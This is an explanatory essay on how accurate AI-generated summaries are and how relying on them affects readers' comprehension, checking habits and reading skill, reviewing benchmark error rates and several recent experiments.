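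Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%. These rates were much higher than on the old articles because Vectara had made the test harder. It did so because the best models had bunched together at the top of the old test, which suggests that they had become quite reliable on short, simple texts. The more powerful models may have done worse because they added inferences and background that the instructions forbade, though some of those additions may have been true.

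Liu and colleagues show that accuracy scores depend heavily on whether a true addition counts as an error. When they checked summaries of science articles against the source alone, the human summaries scored below the average of the five models, partly because people had added explanations that the source lacked. When they checked the same claims against outside sources, the human summaries' scores rose. Across all five kinds of text, human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average for factual accuracy.

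Liu and colleagues also asked people to rank the summaries without knowing who had written them. The human summary beat each model's summary 66% to 90% of the time. On scales from 1 to 5, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 higher for coherence, which a busy reader notices, unlike faithfulness.

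These tests used different texts and counted different things, so their results can't be combined into one rate of improvement. The BBC's two rounds are the closest to a like-for-like comparison, and they show clear improvement within six months. Models released since these tests probably make fewer errors on the same material, but readers may also give them longer and harder documents than they would have in 2024.

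### From one sentence to a whole summary

A low error rate per sentence adds up over a summary. If each sentence is faithful with probability *p*, and errors are independent, a summary of *n* sentences contains at least one error with probability 1 − *pⁿ*. For ten sentences that are each 97% likely to be faithful, that is about 26%.

| Each sentence is faithful | 3 sentences | 10 sentences | 20 sentences |
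|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of the time | 9% | 26% | 46% |
| 99% of the time | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 99.5% of the time | 1.5% | 5% | 10% |

The same formula can convert an error rate for summaries into one for sentences. If Gemini 3 Pro's summaries in Vectara's test had ten sentences each, an error rate of 13.6% would mean that about 98.5% of the sentences were faithful. A company could advertise the 98.5% and a critic could quote the 13.6% for the same summaries.

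Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A model that misunderstands a technical manual will probably get several sentences wrong, and Vectara found higher error rates for long and complex articles. If errors cluster, fewer summaries contain errors, but those that do contain more of them. If summaries have ten sentences and 3% of sentences are wrong, the share of summaries with an error could range from 3%, if every faulty summary is wrong throughout, to 30%, if no summary contains more than one error. The average is 0.3 errors per summary across this range.

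### When the source is also AI-written

Errors become more likely when a model summarises something that another model wrote, as in the exchange about the booking system. Suppose that a manager has ten points, and that the first model's expansion and the second model's summary each have a 97% chance of preserving any given point. The chance that all ten remain intact is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, so nearly half of such exchanges would damage at least one point. Adding a third model with the same error rate would raise that share to 60%.

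Checking the last summary for faithfulness to the memo wouldn't catch all of this damage. The line about better customer service would pass because the memo supports it, even though the first model invented it.

Models broaden claims more often than they narrow them, so a finding that is summarized several times will tend to become more sweeping. A later model can't restore a qualification that an earlier one dropped. Liu and colleagues point out that some search systems use summaries to index documents and choose passages, and that errors in those summaries pass unnoticed into the final answer. Someone who asks such a system a question may never see the faulty summary.

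### One error and thousands of readers

People misread things too, but usually in different ways from one another. Suppose five councillors each read the flood report in a hurry, and each has an independent 30% chance of missing the warning about the west bank. The chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400, so somebody will almost certainly raise it at the meeting. If they all read the same AI summary instead, and it has a 10% chance of leaving the warning out, an average of 4.5 councillors will know about it rather than 3.5. But one time in ten none of them will, and the council will vote without anybody mentioning the risk.

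A summary that thousands of people see, such as an AI Overview, has the same effect on a larger scale. Giving every councillor a separate chatbot summary would help somewhat, but less if they all used the same model, which may tend to drop the same kinds of detail. When Peters and Chin-Yee repeated their test, they found that models overgeneralised at similar rates each time.

Shared errors, unlike thousands of private misreadings, can be found and fixed. In December 2024 an iPhone feature that condensed several news alerts into one told users, under the BBC's name, that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this, and it complained. After further false alerts, Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps in January 2025.

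The case also shows how a wrong attribution can harm the source. Readers had no obvious reason to doubt that the words were the BBC's. In research that the EBU and BBC cite, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors, even though the source hadn't written the summary.

### Which texts a model picks

An AI assistant often has to choose which texts to summarise, and it may favour those that a model wrote. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues gave language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, pairs of unlabelled descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models chose the AI-written description more often than human judges did, which suggests that quality alone doesn't explain their preference. However, there were only a few human judges, so their preferences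 are an unreliable baseline.

Other experiments suggest that the preference depends on the task. When the passages were unlabeled, the 13 models in Haverals and Martin's study had no overall preference between Queneau's and GPT-4's. Liu and colleagues had their five models rank the summaries too, excluding each model's rankings of its own work. The models ranked the human summaries above the AI ones even more often than people did. This may be partly because they were given careful instructions to score informativeness and faithfulness separately, which someone who asks a chatbot "which of these should I read?" doesn't give.

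If the preference holds in everyday use, having a model polish an article may help it get past a reader's AI assistant but put off the reader who opens it if it sounds like a chatbot. Some people also write text specifically to influence the reader's AI.

### Human summaries also mislead

Journal abstracts can overstate a study's results, and a faithful AI summary will repeat the overstatement. Of the 200 abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee collected, 54% had a generalised conclusion. They also cite earlier studies which found that scientists and science reporters often claimed more than the evidence supported.

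Expert summarisers did much better than the models. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise research for doctors. The specialists' conclusions were generalised about as often as the articles' own, but the odds for the AI summaries were nearly five times as high as for the specialists'. If 20% of the specialists' conclusions were generalised, for example, about 55% of the AI's would be. But *Journal Watch* is a demanding comparison. University press offices have more reason to hype a finding, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't compare chatbots with them.

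Most people who choose an AI summary don't have a specialist's summary as an alternative. Somebody with ten minutes for a 140-page report could skim it instead, but would probably also miss the paragraph about the west bank. People who skim know which chapters they skipped, though, and can be cautious about those. An AI summary doesn't show what it left out, and many people don't look for gaps. In research that the EBU and BBC cite, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35.

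## Understanding and dependence

Even a summary without errors may teach its reader less than the full text would. Critics of AI summaries often combine this claim with two others, that readers stop checking summaries against their sources and that they lose the skill or patience to read unaided, but each of the three can be true without the others. A lawyer may learn less about a case from a summary than from the judgment, yet still open the judgment whenever a detail matters and read as well as ever. A hobbyist may learn all they need from summaries, never check one, and find after a year that they can't finish a long article.

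Only the loss of skill or patience is dependence. Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| A summary teaches less than the text | Researchers randomly give people the text or the summary, then test them without either, preferably days later | People's own ratings of how much they learned |
| People stop checking summaries | Records of how often the same people open sources, showing a fall over months | A low rate of checking on one day, since those people may never have checked much |
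| People lose the skill or patience to read unaided | Random assignment to months with or without summaries, then a reading test without AI, repeated some weeks after the summaries stop | A finding that heavy users read badly, since poor readers may be more likely to use summaries |

Researchers have studied learning far more than checking. Nobody seems to have followed readers of AI summaries for months and then tested how well they read without the summaries.

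### Learning from a summary

Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*. In March 2024 they gave 195 Americans aged 18 to 22 five passages from the ACT, a college entrance exam. Each participant read one passage without AI, read a GPT-4 summary in place of another, and used other AI tools, such as a chatbot that answered questions, for the remaining three. After each passage they answered the exam's ten multiple-choice questions without being able to look back at the text.

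Etkin and colleagues split participants by their score on the ordinary passage. Strong readers got 82.5% of the questions right after the full passage and 66.5% after a summary. Weaker readers did better with the summary, scoring 55.4% compared with 44.9% after the full passage. The researchers concluded that AI tools help weaker readers and harm stronger ones.

The weaker readers' gain is doubtful, because the researchers used the same score to sort people and to measure their improvement. Someone who drew a dull passage or guessed badly could land in the weaker group, and would probably do better on the next passage with or without AI. People who landed in the stronger group through luck would probably do worse. All four AI tools appeared to help the weaker group and hurt the stronger one, which is the pattern luck alone would produce.

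Etkin and colleagues also sorted participants by their earlier results on the SAT or ACT, which luck on one passage could not affect.

| Group | Score after the full passage | Score after the AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Higher SAT or ACT results | 76.5% | 67.6% |
| Lower SAT or ACT results | 66.2% | 61.5% |
| Took neither test | 62.1% | 56.8% |

Sorted this way, every group did worse with the summary, although only the fall among people with higher results was statistically significant. Across the whole sample, the average fell from about 69% to 62%. Strong readers therefore lose something when they read only the summary, and there is little reason to think weaker readers gain. Shanahan on Literacy's *AI and Reading Comprehension* is similarly sceptical about AI-simplified texts. It describes the few existing studies as mixed and points out that shorter sentences can make a text look easier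 without improving understanding.

The average loss was less than one question in ten, on an exam about details that a summary has to leave out. A reader who wants only the gist might accept that loss to save time. Readers can learn less from a summary than from its source but still learn more per minute, and a test that compares one text with one summary can't show whether they do.

People who ask a chatbot about a topic often do so instead of reading several texts. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) compared learning from AI answers with learning from ordinary web searches in seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants who used AI answers reported shallower knowledge than those who searched the web, even when both had seen the same core facts. In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated advice that participants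 had written after their research, without knowing which method the writers had used. They found the advice based on AI answers less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET (2025), a news site for librarians. These ratings are better evidence of how well participants understood a topic than the participants' opinions of their own knowledge.

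Melumad and Yun think people learn by choosing links and fitting the contents together, and that a ready-made answer removes this work. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay did not depend on how good their advice was. People who had to act on the advice themselves might have asked the AI more questions or opened its sources.

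School pupils learned less from questioning a chatbot than from taking notes. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues had pupils aged 14 and 15 in seven English schools study two history passages for 10 to 15 minutes each. Every pupil had a chatbot for one passage. For the other, some took notes without it and the rest took notes with it available. Three days later the pupils took a surprise test.

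The 184 pupils who compared the chatbot with plain note-taking averaged 4.00 out of 12 on comprehension for the passage they studied with the chatbot and 4.89 for the one they studied with notes. For remembering facts, they averaged 8.83 and 10.80 out of 20. Scores were also higher with notes and the chatbot together than with the chatbot alone, but by less. The pupils had the passage in front of them throughout, so the chatbot replaced note-taking, not reading. No group simply read the passage, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot was worse than plain reading. The model, GPT-3.5, was far weaker than current models.

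### Summaries that answer the reader's questions

In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn more from a summary if they first ask questions about its subject. Fifty Americans without medical training read experts' plain-language summaries of three medical reviews. For three other reviews, each participant asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions, then read a summary the model wrote from that conversation. Participants scored an average of 9.03 on comprehension with the experts' summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones. Twenty-seven did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse.

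The gain may not come from the personalised wording. Participants met the material twice, once in the conversation and once in the summary. Everyone read the experts' summaries first, so practice may have helped. Of the 83 people who began the study, 50 finished, and they may have been the keenest. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people understood summaries written by humans better than those written by models, so asking questions may have helped more than the model's prose. The experiment compared two kinds of summary, so it can't show whether either teaches as much as the review.

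In a separate test, the researchers had five models write personalised summaries using participants' profiles or earlier questions. These fitted readers' needs better than general summaries did, but more of the explanations the models added lacked support. When GPT-5.2 had details about the reader, the share of its added explanations that the researchers could confirm fell from 64% to 51%. They checked each explanation against only five extracts from the medical literature, so some of the unconfirmed ones may have been true. The smallest models also sometimes added biased descriptions of protected groups, in up to 6.5% of summaries under one method, but GPT-5.2 never did.

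The conversations carried a similar risk. Five participants' scores fell by more than a point with the personalised summaries, and Chan and colleagues found that some of their conversations had turned to speculation or strayed from the review's main findings. A reader who asks leading questions may get a summary that reflects the questions more than the evidence.

Participants rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine measures of quality, including how faithful they seemed, but a participant's ratings barely correlated with how much that participant understood. The English pupils also misjudged what helped them. Of those who compared the chatbot with note-taking, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes, and on average they thought the chatbot had helped them more. Readers who choose summaries because they feel well informed afterwards may not notice what they have missed.

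### Whether readers check

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question on checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. About 70% thought that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Three of the five researchers work for Google, which sells AI products. The researchers acknowledge that there is little research on how people check AI output in everyday life.

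The few observations of actual behaviour show much less checking. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates put questions to nine AI systems and judge whether the answers were accurate. The researchers recorded when participants opened a reference or held the cursor over it to see a preview. Both rates stayed below 25% for every system. Participants checked ChatGPT's references most, previewing them about 22% of the time and opening them about 12%. They still mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for some systems whose references were poor.

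These figures come from 12 people, who may already have known the answers to some of the questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. But the researchers had asked them to judge accuracy, so they had more reason to check than most users do. The survey and the experiment are compatible, because someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say they check some of the time.

Some people don't even read the whole summary. In the academic search experiment by Schott and colleagues, the page showed the first four lines of each AI summary, and participants had to click to see the rest. They made about five searches each with the summaries switched on but expanded a summary only about once. They rated the summaries' reliability 4.77 out of 7 on average, the lowest of their five ratings, so complete trust doesn't explain why they skipped the rest.

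People check an AI answer's sources more when checking takes less effort. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface that lets readers unfold the evidence behind a cited AI answer step by step. People who used it opened more source papers than people who used an ordinary document chatbot, who typically opened two. With the ordinary chatbot, one participant took 47 seconds to get from the answer to the source and then to a question about it, which is probably too long for most readers to repeat for every sentence.

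Skipping the check can be sensible. If checking a summary properly takes 20 minutes, and one summary in ten contains an error that matters to the reader, the reader spends an average of 200 minutes for each error found. That is worthwhile only if a typical error would do enough harm to justify that time. The Mill Lane resident who is deciding whether to sell a house should check the summary of the flood report, but someone who is only curious about the flood probably shouldn't.

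Readers rarely know how often their summaries are wrong, and checking a few tells them little. If one summary in ten has an error, a reader who checks five has a 59% chance of finding no errors. If only one in fifty has an error, the chance is 90%. Five clean checks are therefore likely in both cases, and a reader who takes them as proof that checking is unnecessary will often be wrong.

Nobody has shown that people check summaries less as they get used to them, because that would require records of the same people's checking over time. The nearest evidence is browsing data, and the findings are mixed. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025), which UCLA Anderson Review described, found that early chatbot users eventually searched the web less and visited small websites less often. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found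 that people who took up chatbots visited a wider range of websites and increasingly combined chatbots with ordinary search. Browsing records can't show whether a person who opens a second site after reading a chatbot's answer is checking it or has moved on to another question.

### Reading after the AI has gone

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested what happens when people get help with reading and then lose it. They gave 201 Americans an easy comprehension question, followed by five SAT practice questions. A randomly chosen 104 had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other 97 had only general test-taking tips. The researchers then removed the sidebar and gave everyone three more questions to answer alone.

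After excluding people who failed an attention check or the easy question, the researchers compared 168 participants. Those who had used GPT-5 answered 76% of the last three questions correctly, compared with 89% for the others. They also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1%. The researchers counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage in that time. If a skipped question counts as unanswered, skipping accounts for about half of the gap, and the people who had lost GPT-5 also did somewhat worse on the questions they attempted.

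About ten minutes with a chatbot can't have damaged a skill that takes years to learn. The people without GPT-5 had more practice, because they had just done five similar questions by themselves. Those with GPT-5 may have found the work tiresome after seeing it done instantly. Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest something similar, that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. Participants could also skip questions, and in the earlier fractions experiments the researchers told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty. Someone who lost access to a chatbot halfway through an exam would have much more reason to keep trying.

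The fractions experiments suggest that how people use AI affects how well they later work without it. In the better controlled of the two, which analyzed 585 people, participants who had used GPT-5 later solved 71% of problems without it, against 77% for those who never had it. The difference in how often the two groups skipped problems could be due to chance. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved only 65%, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in fractions to begin with, although the groups had similar scores before the experiment.

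Contractor and Reyes (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use any AI tool, and the others could use only sources such as Google and Wikipedia. All of them then took a test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, both without help.

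Students with access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations (7.2 percentage points) higher on the first test. A week later they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead, although a gap of that size would appear by chance about 7% of the time. Some of the first gain may come from cheating, because students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. When the researchers excluded everyone who admitted to breaking them, the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating can't explain the later gain.

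The gains lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. This comparison is weak because only 9% of AI users, probably six or seven students, relied on it mainly to do the writing. Those students also chose to work that way and may have cared less about the topic.

The experiment did not test summaries. Only 16% of the students who were allowed to use AI had it summarise their reading, while 56% had it explain concepts. The introductory text also took only about five minutes to read, so a summary would have saved them little time.

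### What the reader still does alone

These results don't conflict if different uses of AI replace different parts of the work of reading. A person who reads a long text has to follow its sentences, decide what matters, connect it with what they know and perhaps put it into their own words. A person who reads an AI summary instead still has to follow its sentences, but the AI has already made most of the decisions about what matters. An AI tutor that explains one difficult idea leaves the rest of the work to the reader.

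This would explain why the students at Middlebury gained while Etkin and colleagues' strong readers lost. Students with AI studied for as long as the others, but the AI made some of the work easier, so they spent a smaller share of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Participants who read a summary in place of a passage had nothing else to do with the material before the test. The participants in *RELAY* had to think of questions before they got a summary, which may be why they did better than when they read a prewritten one.

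The explanation also accounts for the people who asked GPT-5 for hints on fractions, since they still had to work out the answers. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to ask for hints or for answers. Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, found some evidence that doesn't fit the explanation. They had people read documents of about 500 words and make margin notes with varying amounts of AI help. In some versions the AI wrote a summary, and in others it asked the reader questions or commented on the reader's notes. Two hours later, the amount of AI help made no measurable difference to comprehension.

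All of Joshi and Vogel's participants had the full document, so they may have learned most of what they needed by reading it, whoever wrote the notes. Each test also had only six questions and could have missed a small effect. But the result is evidence against the rule that more effort always means more learning. So is a result from the English schools, where taking notes with a chatbot available improved on using the chatbot alone by less than taking notes without one did. Effort probably helps most when it goes into understanding the text, and pupils who divide their effort between notes and a chatbot may have less for each.

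The comparison group also changes what a result means. Kreijkes and colleagues compared a chatbot with note-taking, which is a good way to study, while Contractor and Reyes compared AI with whatever students did without it. A chatbot could easily be better than ordinary studying but worse than careful note-taking. For summaries, the most important comparison is often with reading nothing, and no experiment here included it.

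On this account, the same summary should harm learning most when it replaces a text the reader would otherwise have read, and little or not at all when the reader goes on to read the text. Researchers could test this by giving some people a summary before a long article, some only the summary, and some only the article, then quizzing everyone a week later. Another group could use the time saved by a summary to read a second summary or article, to find out whether people who read summaries know less overall or only less about each text.

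### Months instead of minutes

The longest of the experiments above followed people for about a week. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested people as soon as they lost access to the AI, and say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days. *The calculator analogy*, a paper on how to use language models well, also notes that there are no longitudinal studies of their long-term effects yet.

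The same paper reports that four large reviews published in 2025 found mostly positive effects of language models on achievement. Those reviews are weak evidence about what people can do without a model. Kreijkes and colleagues point out that several studies in one review of this kind let students use the model during the assessment, so the scores partly measured the model's work.

Some studies of other skills last longer or test people after they lose the AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. They also cite an observational study suggesting that doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies may have become less skilled without it. Neither study involved reading. An adult who reads only summaries of long reports still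 reads messages, signs and news all day, and so practises reading far more than a doctor practises colonoscopy without AI. Stamina for long texts may be more at risk, because people who rely on summaries have few other chances to practise it.

A proper test of whether relying on summaries makes people worse at reading long texts would take several months. Researchers could ask half of a group of regular readers to use summaries of their long documents and the other half to read the documents in full. Before the study, at the end, and a month later, they would give everyone a long text to read without AI and measure how well they understood it and how soon they gave up on it. If the groups differed at the end of the study but not a month later, that would suggest a change of habit, while a lasting difference would suggest a loss of skill. Keeping the second group away from summaries would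 be difficult, because search engines and phones now show them to people who haven't asked for them.

If reading habits change as slowly as search habits did in Padilla and colleagues' browsing study, a week-long experiment will miss the change.
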